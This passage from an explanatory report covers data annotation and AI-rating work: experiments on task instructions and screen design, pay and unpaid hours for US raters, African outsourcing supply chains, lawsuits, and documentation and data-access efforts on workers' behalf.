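Researchers can measure a requester's influence by giving similar workers different versions of the same task. For *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Johann Laux, Fabian Stephany and Alice Liefgreen had 307 people on Prolific judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One group received detailed rules, which allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm and required ramps to have a handrail. Another received the rules without these details. A third group was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half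 of the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 fee if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detailed rules | 85.6% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| General standard | 74.9% |
| Bonus available | 80.1% |
| No bonus | 78.2% |

Detailed rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points over the general standard, while the bonus raised it by about two. People with the rules took roughly 0.4 seconds longer per photograph. The researchers did not count the cost of writing the rules, but a requester pays it only once.

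Part of the 11-point gain came from the answer key, which one of the researchers had prepared using the detailed rules. A participant given only the general standard who accepted a gentle ramp without a handrail would have lost marks under a rule they had never seen, much like the Indian team whose client rejected its dry-grass labels. The experiment shows that rules help people give the requester's answers, but it can't show how much better they became at recognising entrances that a wheelchair user could manage.

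The instructions also affected workers' chances of earning the bonus. Someone who is right 85.6% of the time has about an 84% chance of getting at least eight answers out of ten right, but at 74.9% accuracy the chance is only 52%. When pay depends on accuracy, workers lose money because of vague instructions.

It is still unknown whether higher pay would reduce chatbot use. In *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) planned to recruit about 3,000 people on Prolific for tasks that include data labelling, while varying the basic pay, bonus, technical safeguards and penalties for using AI. The trial is due to end on December 31, 2026. Its design separates two possible effects of higher pay, which might attract different people to the task (hidden type) or make the same people more careful (hidden action).

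### Experiments on screen design

The layout of the screen can change labels. In late 2022, Kern, Eckman and colleagues had 917 people on Prolific label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023). Everyone saw the same definitions but used one of five screen designs, assigned at random.

When both questions appeared on one screen, annotators labelled 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. When they answered the hate-speech question for their whole batch before starting on offensive language, the figure was 33.5%, a difference of nearly 600 labels out of about 9,000 per design. The share labelled as offensive language ranged from 51.6% to 59.0% across designs, and was again lowest with the single screen. The single screen also needed the fewest clicks, so annotators may have been quicker to choose "neither".

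Because these tweets have no agreed correct labels, the experiment cannot show which design was best. But a requester who used only one design would have had no sign that the design mattered, and might have blamed the annotators for any odd results.

*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that annotators also became slightly less likely to label a post hateful or offensive as they worked through a batch. In another of Beck's experiments, annotators checked suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) gives an example in which the AI lists a company's emissions as 523 but the table beside it shows 533. Annotators who were more sceptical of AI did better. Annotators corrected fewer errors when they had to enter the right figure themselves than when they only had to flag the mistake,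 so a requester who wants errors found should make them easy to report.

Showing annotators where software is uncertain can also help. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), 120 people corrected boxes that software had drawn around objects, and half of them could see where the software was least certain. That group's boxes were more accurate than the other group's by 0.4 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the initial quality of the software's boxes, although it remained significant for the harder images.

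### Three explanations for a kappa of 0.4

Suppose two annotators sort 100 posts into "hateful" and "not hateful", and each uses both labels 50 times. They agree on 70 posts, which gives a kappa of 0.4, a score many requesters would consider poor. The disagreement could come from cheating, unclear instructions, hidden chatbot use or something else.

- **Careless work.** One annotator reads only 40 posts and guesses the other 60. The two agree on the 40 and, by luck, on about 30 of the rest.
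- **An ambiguous rule.** Fifteen posts quote a slur in order to condemn it, and 15 insult a government in words that could also apply to its people. The guideline covers neither. One annotator marks only the quoted slurs as hateful, and the other only the insults.
- **Honest disagreement.** The guideline asks whether a joke is demeaning. Both annotators understand the question, but they differ on 30 jokes, with each finding 15 demeaning that the other does not.

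The requester sees 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.4 every time, so the score can't reveal the cause. More evidence could.

| Extra evidence | Careless work | Ambiguous rule | Honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same posts a month later | One annotator changes many answers | Both mostly repeat their answers | Both mostly repeat their answers |
| Posts with obvious answers | One annotator gets about 30% wrong | Both do well | Both do well |
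| Written reasons | One annotator's reasons don't fit the posts | They interpret the rule differently | They interpret the joke differently |
| A clearer rule for quotes and governments | Little change | Most disagreement disappears | Little change |

Requesters can collect annotators' reasons simply. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators chose a label, explained their choice in writing and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Eckman and colleagues also recommend testing instructions on a few annotators and letting them flag ambiguities before collecting thousands of labels.

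This evidence can still mislead a requester. A new rule that all jokes about nationality count as hateful would also raise agreement, but only because annotators would stop giving their own opinion. An annotator who uses a chatbot could pass most of these tests by giving consistent answers and plausible reasons. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, warns that careful, coherent answers are no longer reliable evidence of good data. If both annotators gave all 100 posts to the same chatbot, they might agree on nearly every one, and the requester would see an excellent kappa without getting either person's judgement.

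### Discarding an answer and refusing to pay

Requesters often reject an answer and refuse to pay for it in a single decision, but refusing payment calls for stronger evidence. If an answer has a 40% chance of being a chatbot's, a researcher can reasonably exclude it and report the exclusion. Refusing to pay for it carries a 60% chance of punishing someone who did the work.

Xu and Malkin kept the decisions separate and paid everyone, whatever they suspected. Paying the 46 people they flagged in the groups that could copy and paste cost about $59, at $1.25 for the short survey and $2.50 for the long one. A company buying a million labels could not be as lenient, but it could still pay a worker for a first doubtful batch, stop giving them more tasks, and check its own instructions before hiring a replacement.

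## Training and rating chatbots in the United States and Africa

Companies that build chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers. In a typical task, a worker reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The company then trains its model to produce more answers like it. Other workers write sample answers, check facts or try to provoke the chatbot into giving dangerous advice. Two acceptable answers can differ in many ways, so these workers depend even more on the requester's idea of quality than workers who draw boxes around cars in images.

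### Pay and unpaid hours in the United States

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers this kind of work in the United States. AWU-CWA is a union for workers at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and at its contractors. TechEquity is an advocacy group for economic fairness in the tech industry. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them by video call. They published the results on September 30, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025). The respondents worked for 28 firms and platforms, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

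Median pay was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. That comes to $22,620 a year for someone who has work in all 52 weeks.

| Employment status | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

Contractors seem almost as well paid as full-time employees, but only 21 of them gave a usable wage figure. US law also does not guarantee contractors a minimum wage or overtime.

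The hourly figures also leave out much of the time people spend at their computers. Two-thirds of respondents waited at least three hours a week for tasks to appear, and 26% waited more than eight. Only 30% said their employer paid for this time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight unpaid averages $11.76 an hour, less than the $13.75 minimum wage in Missouri, where one of the interviewed raters lived. Just 22 respondents had ever calculated their own pay this way, and 73% of those thought they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period.

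About a quarter of respondents, including 56% of contractors, received no pay for training. More than half took unpaid tests to qualify for jobs, similar to the screening tasks that many requesters set on Mechanical Turk. A worker who had used several platforms, including Scale AI's Outlier, said people could pass such a test and still get no work.

Many respondents still wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved, because they could work at home and choose their hours. A third reported a disability, and one rater had left an on-campus job after catching Covid three times. People who can't easily work elsewhere are less able to reject bad terms, as Miceli and Posada found in Venezuela.

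According to TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, the two groups recruited through social media and workers' networks, and told people that the survey would support organisations "working to build worker power". Workers with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for US data workers in general. The report also overstates how often respondents receive tasks for which they lack training. It says this happens "regularly" to 87% of them, but that figure includes people to whom it happens about once a month. For 46% it happened several times a week or more.

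### Time limits, scores and suspensions

Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task, similar to the handling times at the Indian centre that supported shops without tills. More than half of these respondents said the time was often too short for accurate work. A Telus rater described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. He believed a rater who took ten minutes would be paid for only five, which would reduce the $14 an hour that some Telus raters earned to $7.

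On some Outlier projects, workers earned nothing if they ran out of time on a task. One former worker had two hours to make a chatbot break its rules and received no pay if the attempt failed. If such a task paid $40 an hour and the worker had a 60% chance of succeeding, average pay would be $24 an hour. The requester would still learn from each failure, without paying for it, that its model had withstood two hours of attacks.

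Only 14% of respondents found it completely clear what they had to do to remain in good standing. A GlobalLogic rater in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover many of the answers she or her colleagues saw. One rater wrote in Fortune (2024) that Google set raters' time limits and decided which ratings counted as correct, even though another company employed them.

Raters could also misjudge answers. In late 2024, Google stopped encouraging them to skip specialist answers they could not assess, and told them to rate the parts they understood. One rater in Arkansas was certain that a chatbot had made a dangerous mistake by suggesting ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder caused by some medicines. But in a 2013 guideline, the American Academy of Neurology concluded that ginkgo extract probably reduces the symptoms. The chatbot may still have overstated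 the benefit, but a neurologist would have been better able to judge that.

Employers sometimes told raters to use chatbots, a practice that other requesters try to prevent. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater, said that supervisors told raters to ask Gemini, Google's chatbot, when they did not know something, because an hour of independent research took too long. If Gemini's answer to the rater repeats an error in the response being rated, the rater will approve the error.

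Thirty-one per cent of respondents had been suspended, usually without pay. Outlier suspended one worker for violating its "community guidelines" and answered questions with what looked like an automated email. Three months later, a manager the worker happened to know had the account restored. The worker concluded that software had flagged the account for no good reason, though Outlier may have had an undisclosed reason. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, also describes unpaid training and an unpaid suspension. Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions.

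### How the companies responded

*Ghost Workers* includes no replies from the companies. In response to similar complaints, Google told the Guardian that raters' work helps it measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models", according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. GlobalLogic, which paid its US raters $16 to $21 an hour, declined to comment, according to the copy of the Guardian article in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

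In its answer, Google distinguishes measuring a model from training it. But if the company uses ratings to choose between two versions of a product, raters influence what the public sees without changing either version. One GlobalLogic worker also rewrote chatbot answers and drafted instructions for training Google's products, according to The Nation (2025). The article also reports that workers hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues.

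Scale AI said it made its pay bands clear and matched or exceeded the local minimum wage, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP. Pay above the minimum can still fall below it once unpaid hours are included, so this does not settle the complaints about waiting and training. The company also said it warned workers about disturbing content and let them leave a task at any time. In the US survey, a Telus worker feared that opting out of such content might leave them with no tasks.

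### Mapping the African supply chain

Much of the same industry's work takes place in Africa, where outsourcing firms employ annotators and content moderators, who check posts against a platform's rules. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) tried to identify these firms and their clients. The African Content Moderators Union and PersonalData.IO, a Swiss non-profit, conducted the research between August 2024 and March 2025, and five union officers are among the authors.

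The union's members listed companies from their own experience and looked up the companies' offices and clients on corporate websites. They knew that firms change names and that some describe data work as "call centre services", which an outsider could easily have missed. Their map shows 17 major firms. Ten operate in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries, while some others recruit people to work remotely. Six of the 17 have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe.

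The map is less reliable on size and clients. It lists more than three million employees for Africashore, which is more than Walmart has worldwide, and the 82,000 listed for Majorel Kenya are probably the whole Majorel group's staff. Pidoux and colleagues found client information for only seven firms. They link Hugo to Google and Meta, for example, and Realm Digital to Standard Bank and Vodacom. Because these firms often provide other services, a listed client may have hired one to answer customers' calls rather than label data.

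The project also surveyed 81 workers through the union's network. Nearly all were content moderators, though 21 had labelled data, and 67 were unemployed when they answered. Most had worked in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama. The answers therefore reflect the experience of former Sama moderators more than that of data workers across 43 countries.

Among those who described their contracts, 24% had one shorter than three months and 11% had none. Of the 58 people who answered the salary question, 47 reported earning $500 a month or less, compared with an average of $590 in Kenya. Forty of 63 people complained of unclear job expectations, 42 complained of strict confidentiality agreements and 52 said they feared reprisals for speaking up. The German government's development agency, GIZ (2026), also describes data workers in Africa and Asia who lack written terms.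 Some moderators in Kenya and Nigeria have obtained their contracts only by using European data-protection law.

### When workers know the client

The survey didn't ask whether workers knew the final client, but 15 people named Facebook or its owner, Meta, among their employers. Moderators can often see which company's posts they are checking, while people who take small tasks through a platform may see only a project's nickname. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found that a project called "Spoofy Doo" on Telus's platform paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that looked like security-camera footage. The listing did not name the buyer. Another project paid Americans $25, Brazilians $9 and Indians $7 for pictures and videos of identity documents, also without identifying the recipient.

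*How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a Sama employee, whom it calls Grace, who knew she was working for Meta. She used Meta's own software to train its AI systems, and the software recorded her output and her bathroom breaks. She earned about $230 a month before tax.

In February 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Meta's camera glasses captured intimate footage. Grace said that Meta emptied the task queue that night and managers began looking for whoever had talked to the journalists. On April 16, Sama announced that it was laying off more than 1,000 employees because Meta was ending the contract. According to Grace, managers blamed the newspaper report, but neither Meta nor Sama responded to Arends, so Meta's reason is uncertain. Grace had no say in the decision despite her knowledge of the client, and her years at Sama didn't protect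 her.

### What SOMO found about the intermediaries

Sama is one of at least 30 intermediaries that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use for data work, according to SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026). SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, relied on public sources and did not review the contracts between these companies and their suppliers. It found terms that pay workers per task, and only if the client approves the result. Workers under these terms risk going unpaid for rejected work, as workers on Mechanical Turk do, but they also have an intermediary between them and the client.

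Intermediaries have little bargaining power when they depend on a few clients. SOMO found some that got between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client. Google, which provided about 30% of Appen's revenue, ended its contract with the company in 2024. Appen then cut $13.5 million in costs and at least 100 direct employees.

A year earlier, US raters on Appen's Google project had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it ended the contract to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. A supplier that sees this happen may hesitate to agree to future raises, although the timing alone does not prove that Google was punishing Appen for this one.

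Workers have sometimes won more lasting protection by bargaining together. In 2024, staff who worked on Google Help for the contractor Accenture negotiated a union contract with 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks of severance pay and a ban on keystroke and mouse monitoring.

In reply to SOMO, Amazon said that it worked with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers, and Appen said that it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025. Scale AI emphasised that contributors choose when and how much they work. Amazon also recommends data-work suppliers to its cloud customers. SOMO found that Amazon screens these suppliers for cybersecurity and checks that their employees sign confidentiality agreements, but found no sign that it checks working conditions.

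### Kenya's Data Labelers Association

Data workers in Nairobi have formed the Data Labelers Association, which had 800 members in October 2025 and was preparing a code of conduct for the big labelling platforms. Its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, told AFP that he had spent whole days outlining wounds in photographs of dead people without mental health support. He also said that people could work long hours for very little pay and then not receive it.

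The association campaigns for higher pay, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026). These agreements can prevent someone who has rated chatbots for years from telling their next employer what they did. A US worker raised the same problem in *Ghost Workers*.

The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to label pornography for eight hours a day. In a second job, he wrote the messages of supposed AI companions, using personas that software assigned to him. He suspected that the customers were in the United States, and they may have believed they were talking to a machine.

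Joan Kinyua, the association's president, told Arends that people doing the same work directly for Meta would have good pay and protection from harm. In her view, large companies obey labour law where governments enforce it, but Kenya requires little of them. A code of conduct can set out what workers want, but the association would still need the platforms or the government to act on it. Many of the platforms' clients are abroad and can move the work elsewhere, as Google did when it left Appen.

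### Doctors, lawyers and other specialists

Scarce skills can greatly raise pay. In October 2026, recruiters advertised up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor and similar platforms also recruit doctors and engineers, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for this kind of work. A year earlier, however, Outlier was offering only $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, the Malay language or coding in Spanish.

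EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) describes a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor earned in a week. But most published figures are maximum rates from job listings, which do not show how many hours people get. A lawyer who worked six hours a week for eight weeks at $400 an hour would make $19,200, less than the US survey's median worker would make in a full year.

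A lawyer with other clients can also turn down a project that looks badly run, which Olivia, the Venezuelan worker who needed insulin, could not do. This bargaining power comes from having other ways to earn a living, and a degree alone does not provide it. A scientist with a PhD told the *Ghost Workers* interviewers that the company had recruited biology experts, then given nearly all of them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. "No matter what we do, we're going to get paid the same," one PhD holder said. The engineering graduates in Indian annotation firms had a similar experience.

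Expertise doesn't always give workers more control over what counts as correct, even when the company depends on it. A company hires a lawyer partly because its own staff can't judge legal answers, and it needs another lawyer's help to write reliable gold questions. Yet one former Outlier worker, an expert in business, said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their answers. When workers appealed, managers often told them to improve their average by completing more tasks instead of dealing with the appeal.

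There is little evidence that highly paid workers get better information about clients or scoring. *Ghost Workers* does not report specialists' answers separately, so it cannot show whether they understood the scoring better than other raters. Bianet describes even elite workers as expendable. Eastern Eye reports that workers on Outlier, which recruits both specialists and generalists, said projects could disappear without notice. Specialists may therefore know as little as generalists about when a job will end.

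The platform may know a great deal about the specialist. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria over Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelancers. Noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers recorded keystrokes and mouse movements, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the records could be turned into a video of an entire work session. Workers also had to submit identity documents and video of their faces.

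Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it disclosed its practices and that contributors agreed to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing when *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reviewed the dispute on November 3. A source told Eastern Eye that the monitoring was meant to ensure accurate payment. It could serve that purpose and also help detect hidden chatbot use. But a company with such detailed records could easily tell a suspended worker what had gone wrong.

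Scarce skills therefore give some workers higher pay and more freedom to refuse a job, but don't reliably give them more information or protection from sudden removal.

### Lawsuits, settlements and rulings

Several US lawsuits accuse Scale AI of failing to pay workers, wrongly treating them as contractors or exposing them to traumatic material without enough protection. Scale AI declined to comment on the cases to AFP in October 2025. Surge AI, another company that supplies people to train models, also faced legal action, according to the AFP report reproduced in Casilli's *New Report by AFP*. In the same report, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said it required pay of at least $16 an hour.

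Clarkson Law Firm, which represents data workers, alleges unpaid training, tasks that paid nothing if workers missed unrealistic deadlines, and automated decisions that workers could not appeal. Workers gave very similar accounts in the US survey and to AlgorithmWatch, although all three sources relied mainly on people who had chosen to come forward.

The dispute over contractors has led to at least one large payment. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that it had misclassified workers in California, according to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million*. Under California's usual test, a worker is an employee unless the company can show all three of the following:

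- The company does not control how the person does the work.
- The work falls outside the company's usual business.
- The person runs an independent business of the same kind.

A company that sells labelled data would have trouble meeting the second condition for its annotators. But the settlement ended the claim without a court ruling, so it does not establish that Scale AI broke the law or that other platforms' workers are employees.

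Pidoux and colleagues cite a 2023 report that a Kenyan court had declared moderators to be Meta's employees, a decision Meta planned to appeal. They also cite a 2024 report that Meta had lost an appeal over whether Kenyan courts could hear a case moderators had brought against it. The second ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether Meta had mistreated the moderators.

SOMO found terms that require some workers to give up collective legal action. Under such terms, someone who lost $80 when a two-hour task expired would have to pursue the claim alone, and even an hour of a lawyer's time would probably cost more than the $80.

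## Documentation, ethical principles and legal rights to information

A worker who wants to challenge a suspension or an unpaid task needs evidence, such as a contract, a score or the reason for a rejection. The employer or platform usually holds that evidence and seldom volunteers it. Researchers, workers' groups and lawmakers have tried several ways to get information disclosed, but some inform people other than the workers, and only the legal measures give workers a right to demand it.

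| Attempt | What information moves | From whom to whom | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdWorkSheets | How people labelled a dataset, who they were and what they earned | Dataset maker to later users | A conference or journal that requires it |
| Shared project documents | Purpose, rules, team and pay; workers' questions | Both ways between client and workers | Client and firm, if their contract covers it |
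| The 2025 principles | Purpose, conditions and a contact | Academic requester to worker | A university or association that adopts them |
| Data Workers' Inquiry | Working conditions | Workers to the public | Nobody |
| EU data-protection law | Contracts, scores and other personal records | Employer or platform to worker | Regulators and courts |
| EU Platform Work Directive | How software judges workers; reasons for decisions | Platform to worker | National authorities and courts, once national law is in force |

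### What CrowdWorkSheets asks

CrowdWorkSheets, by Díaz and colleagues, is a set of 25 questions for people who publish datasets labelled by crowdworkers. The first questions ask what is subjective about the task, what risks it posed and whether annotators knew about them beforehand. Others cover the choice of annotators, the platform and the pay. The last ask how individual answers became final labels and whether annotators can later withdraw their data.

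The worked example is an imaginary project to rate 20,000 tweets for toxicity. Each team member rates 50 tweets, and the team then runs small pilots and picks the wording that confuses the fewest people. It looks for annotators who have experienced online harassment, tells them it expects disagreement, and explains the purpose. Someone who later builds a moderation filter from the data would learn that these annotators were probably quicker than most people to call a tweet toxic.

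Annotators would get little from this document because, by the time it appeared, they would have finished the work and either received their pay or lost it. None of the 25 questions covers how many submissions the requester rejected, so a requester who refused to pay a third of its workers could answer them all truthfully without revealing this. The imaginary team also screens out answers that come back too quickly, which can penalise experienced workers. Fast workers would need to know about this rule before starting, but the document would describe it only afterwards, for data users.

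The questions could still help workers indirectly, because a requester who must explain how it tested its instructions has a reason to test them. A hypothetical project can't show whether this happens. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reports that adoption has been limited, partly because no formal system enforces it. Conferences could change that for published research, but not for companies that never publish their data. By 2022, the dataset track at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required a similar form with each new dataset, according to *Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022).

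### Documents designed with data workers

Miceli and colleagues wanted documents that would be useful during the work. From May 2019 to November 2021 they collaborated with Alamo in Buenos Aires and with the Sofia firm where Ali and Eva worked, called Action Data in this study. They held 33 interviews, developed prototypes with the participants and ran five design workshops. Interpreters let people speak their own language, and facilitators kept managers from taking over the discussion. The researchers had planned to consult workers, managers and clients equally, but later concentrated on the workers, who usually had no say in how the work was organised.

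The participants wanted documents that describe the task, the team and the pay to workers and also let workers send comments back to the requester. In the petrol-station project, for example, the client could have stated its purpose in such a document at the start. The annotators could have added their question about ambulances, and the client's dated answer would have settled it for the next team too.

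Miceli and colleagues call such a document a boundary object, something that different groups use in different ways although its core stays the same. Their example is a city map, in which a botanist looks for gardens and an administrator for district borders. An annotator would look in the project document for the current rule, while a manager might look there for proof that the client had changed it.

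The study's findings cover what such documents need to contain and how to design them, but they don't show that better documents raise pay or reduce rework. They also come from the same two firms as the group's earlier research. Managers took part in the workshops, so some workers may have withheld complaints. In everyday use, the client would still decide whether to answer a question, and a confidentiality agreement like Alamo's could keep the purpose out of the document.

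Inviting people to take part doesn't necessarily give them influence. *Power to the People?* (2022) points out that the Data Card Playbook, a set of group activities for documenting datasets, gives participants predefined roles because its main aim is a better dataset. An annotator in such a role might help clarify the definition of "Latino" but have no chance to ask why a phone needs the label.

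For *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues (2026) ran annotation workshops in several languages with journalists and activists, who annotated news about gender-related violence. They report that the workshops encouraged dialogue and unsettled assumptions about whose knowledge counted. But these annotators had their own interest in the subject, which someone matching shirts for an online shop probably doesn't. Gao and her colleagues also note that few empirical studies have examined how to put alternative principles for data work into practice.

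### The 2025 principles applied to one task

*Ethics of Data Work* (Yang, Strippel et al., 2025), published in June, sets out principles for academic requesters. It followed two focus groups and two workshops at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, and two of its nine authors belonged to Turkopticon, the Mechanical Turk workers' group. The principles make researchers responsible for the people who label their data, even when a platform or firm acts as an intermediary.

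Suppose a university team has 6,000 social media posts from a flood and wants three workers to mark whether each one is a request for help. The table compares a careful version of this task with what the principles recommend.

| Part of the task | What the flood team does | What the principles recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Says on the first screen that the labels will train software to find people who need rescue | Openness about the purpose, at the start or the end |
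| Trial | Pays ten workers to label 50 posts each | Testing the instructions on people outside the team, if possible |
| Pay | Sets the price from the time measured in the trial | A living wage and a fair estimate of the time |
| Rejection | Names the post, the expected answer and the rule | Caution, because rejections can damage a worker's record |
| Contact | Names a researcher who replies within two days | Contact details for questions and disputes |
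| Appeal | Has a colleague who did not reject the work decide | No formal appeal |

The paid trial, the written reasons and the appeal therefore go beyond the principles. Other proposals come closer to these three measures. Yang and colleagues cite guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, that call for a pilot before a project starts. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) recommends that platforms limit rejections and consider mediating disputes between workers and clients.

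The trial matters most for pay. If the team members need 20 seconds a post and want to pay $15 an hour, they will offer about 8.3 cents a post. But workers in the trial take 30 minutes to read the instructions and label 50 posts, an average of 36 seconds a post. At 8.3 cents they would earn only $8.33 an hour, so the team raises the price to 15 cents. The trial costs $75 and the 18,000 labels cost $2,700, before platform fees. Slower workers will still earn less than $15 an hour, which the team could prevent by basing the price on a slower worker's time instead of the average.

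The written reasons would help with a post such as "My grandmother is on Mill Street and the water is rising". A worker marks it as a request for help, but the answer key doesn't, because the writer doesn't ask for anything. If the team rejects the answer and gives that reason, the worker can reply that a rescue service would want to know about the grandmother. The colleague who hears the appeal agrees, pays the worker and changes the rule, and the team then checks similar posts. Without a reason or someone to contact, the worker would have lost 15 cents and the team would have trained the software to ignore such posts.

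The choice of wage standard can matter more than the trial. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, researchers should respect the minimum hourly rate where the work is done. In Venezuela, where the legal minimum was about a dollar a month in March 2021, a requester could have followed that rule while paying less than a cent an hour. The 2025 principles instead recommend a living wage or, where there is none, the standards of the country where the research institution is based.

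Nobody can enforce the principles until a university or professional association adopts them. Yang and colleagues plan to work with associations on this and are building a tool to help requesters write instructions. They found that even well-intentioned academics had trouble turning ethical concerns into practice. There is no evidence yet that the principles have changed what requesters do.

The Fairwork project at the University of Oxford provides some evidence about a similar approach. It publicly scores companies against principles on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sama at first met none of the thresholds, then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but dropped to 3 in the next assessment. The paper adds that Fairwork relied on the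 company's voluntary cooperation. Public scores can apparently lead companies to make changes, though these may not last.

### Letting workers choose the questions

In most research on data work, including participatory research, academics decide what to investigate. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, data workers choose an issue at their own workplace, write the research questions, study the issue with their colleagues and decide how to present their findings. Nineteen workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany have produced reports, films, comics and other pieces this way.

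They chose topics that a study of label quality could easily miss. Alexis Chávez examined how Amazon's practice of paying some Mechanical Turk workers in gift cards made them dependent on the company. Yasser Yousef Alrayes filmed his life as a student and annotator in Syria, including the poor training that annotators receive. Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, a clinical psychologist and former content moderator, designed a mental health programme for data workers.

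The Data Workers' Inquiry came out of fieldwork in which the researcher asked the questions. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli recalls meeting Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labelled satellite images for drones, and describes the project as an attempt to put research in the hands of people living those realities. Pidoux and colleagues' mapping of African annotation firms shared control in another way, with the moderators' union and its Swiss partner agreeing on how to divide the budget, writing the data-management plan together and meeting online every week.

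Workers who choose the research questions can leave things out, as academics do. A worker who depends on a platform might avoid a subject that could get colleagues banned, and people willing to publish under their own names may be unusually critical or secure. The 19 inquiries are first-hand accounts from particular workplaces, so they can't show how common a problem is, and requesters are free to ignore them.

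### Why warnings about distressing work vary

Some information matters before a worker accepts a task, above all whether the task contains violence or abuse. To find out how requesters decide whether to warn workers, Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people who had designed crowdsourced tasks with sensitive content. Sixteen worked in industry and seven at universities, and all but one were in the United States.

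The designers had no common standard for what counts as harmful. One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen similar material online, while another reviewed the material with colleagues to agree on a limit. They also disagreed about what counts as a warning. Some described the content and its possible effects in detail, others thought an accurate task description was enough, and one listed keywords such as "toxicity". The designer who used keywords also told workers that they could leave at any time without harming their standing, but did not pay those who left early.

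Most designers had little support from their employers. One company checked every task before posting it, which seems to have been exceptional. Another had a policy on informing workers, but its employee said that "there would be no consequences" for ignoring it. University ethics boards had exempted all the academics' projects from the stricter rules for research on people. Prolific made warnings easier to add than Mechanical Turk did. One otherwise helpful platform showed its feedback form only to workers who finished a task. This missed the workers who mattered most, those who quit, so a designer improvised a pop-up for them.

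Designers also disagreed about whether warnings damage the data. Several feared that workers would answer differently or stay away, and one left Prolific's sensitivity filters off to get rawer reactions. Another noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly, and suspected that the workers were avoiding painful memories. This is one designer's impression, and tired or underpaid workers also write short answers. The study interviewed no workers and did not compare tasks with and without warnings. Designers who never think about the subject were less likely to volunteer for an hour-long interview about it, so practice may be worse than these interviews suggest.

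### Five access requests to Sama and Teleperformance

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation has a month to respond, or up to three in complex cases. Tighanimine and colleagues helped five African data workers use this right. Three in Kenya wrote to Teleperformance, an outsourcing company based in Paris, and two in Nigeria wrote to Sama, which has offices in the Netherlands.

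The workers first listed the data they knew their employers had collected. A data-protection officer at PersonalData.IO, the Swiss partner, helped them draft requests. The workers sent these themselves and followed up as many as three times. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025.

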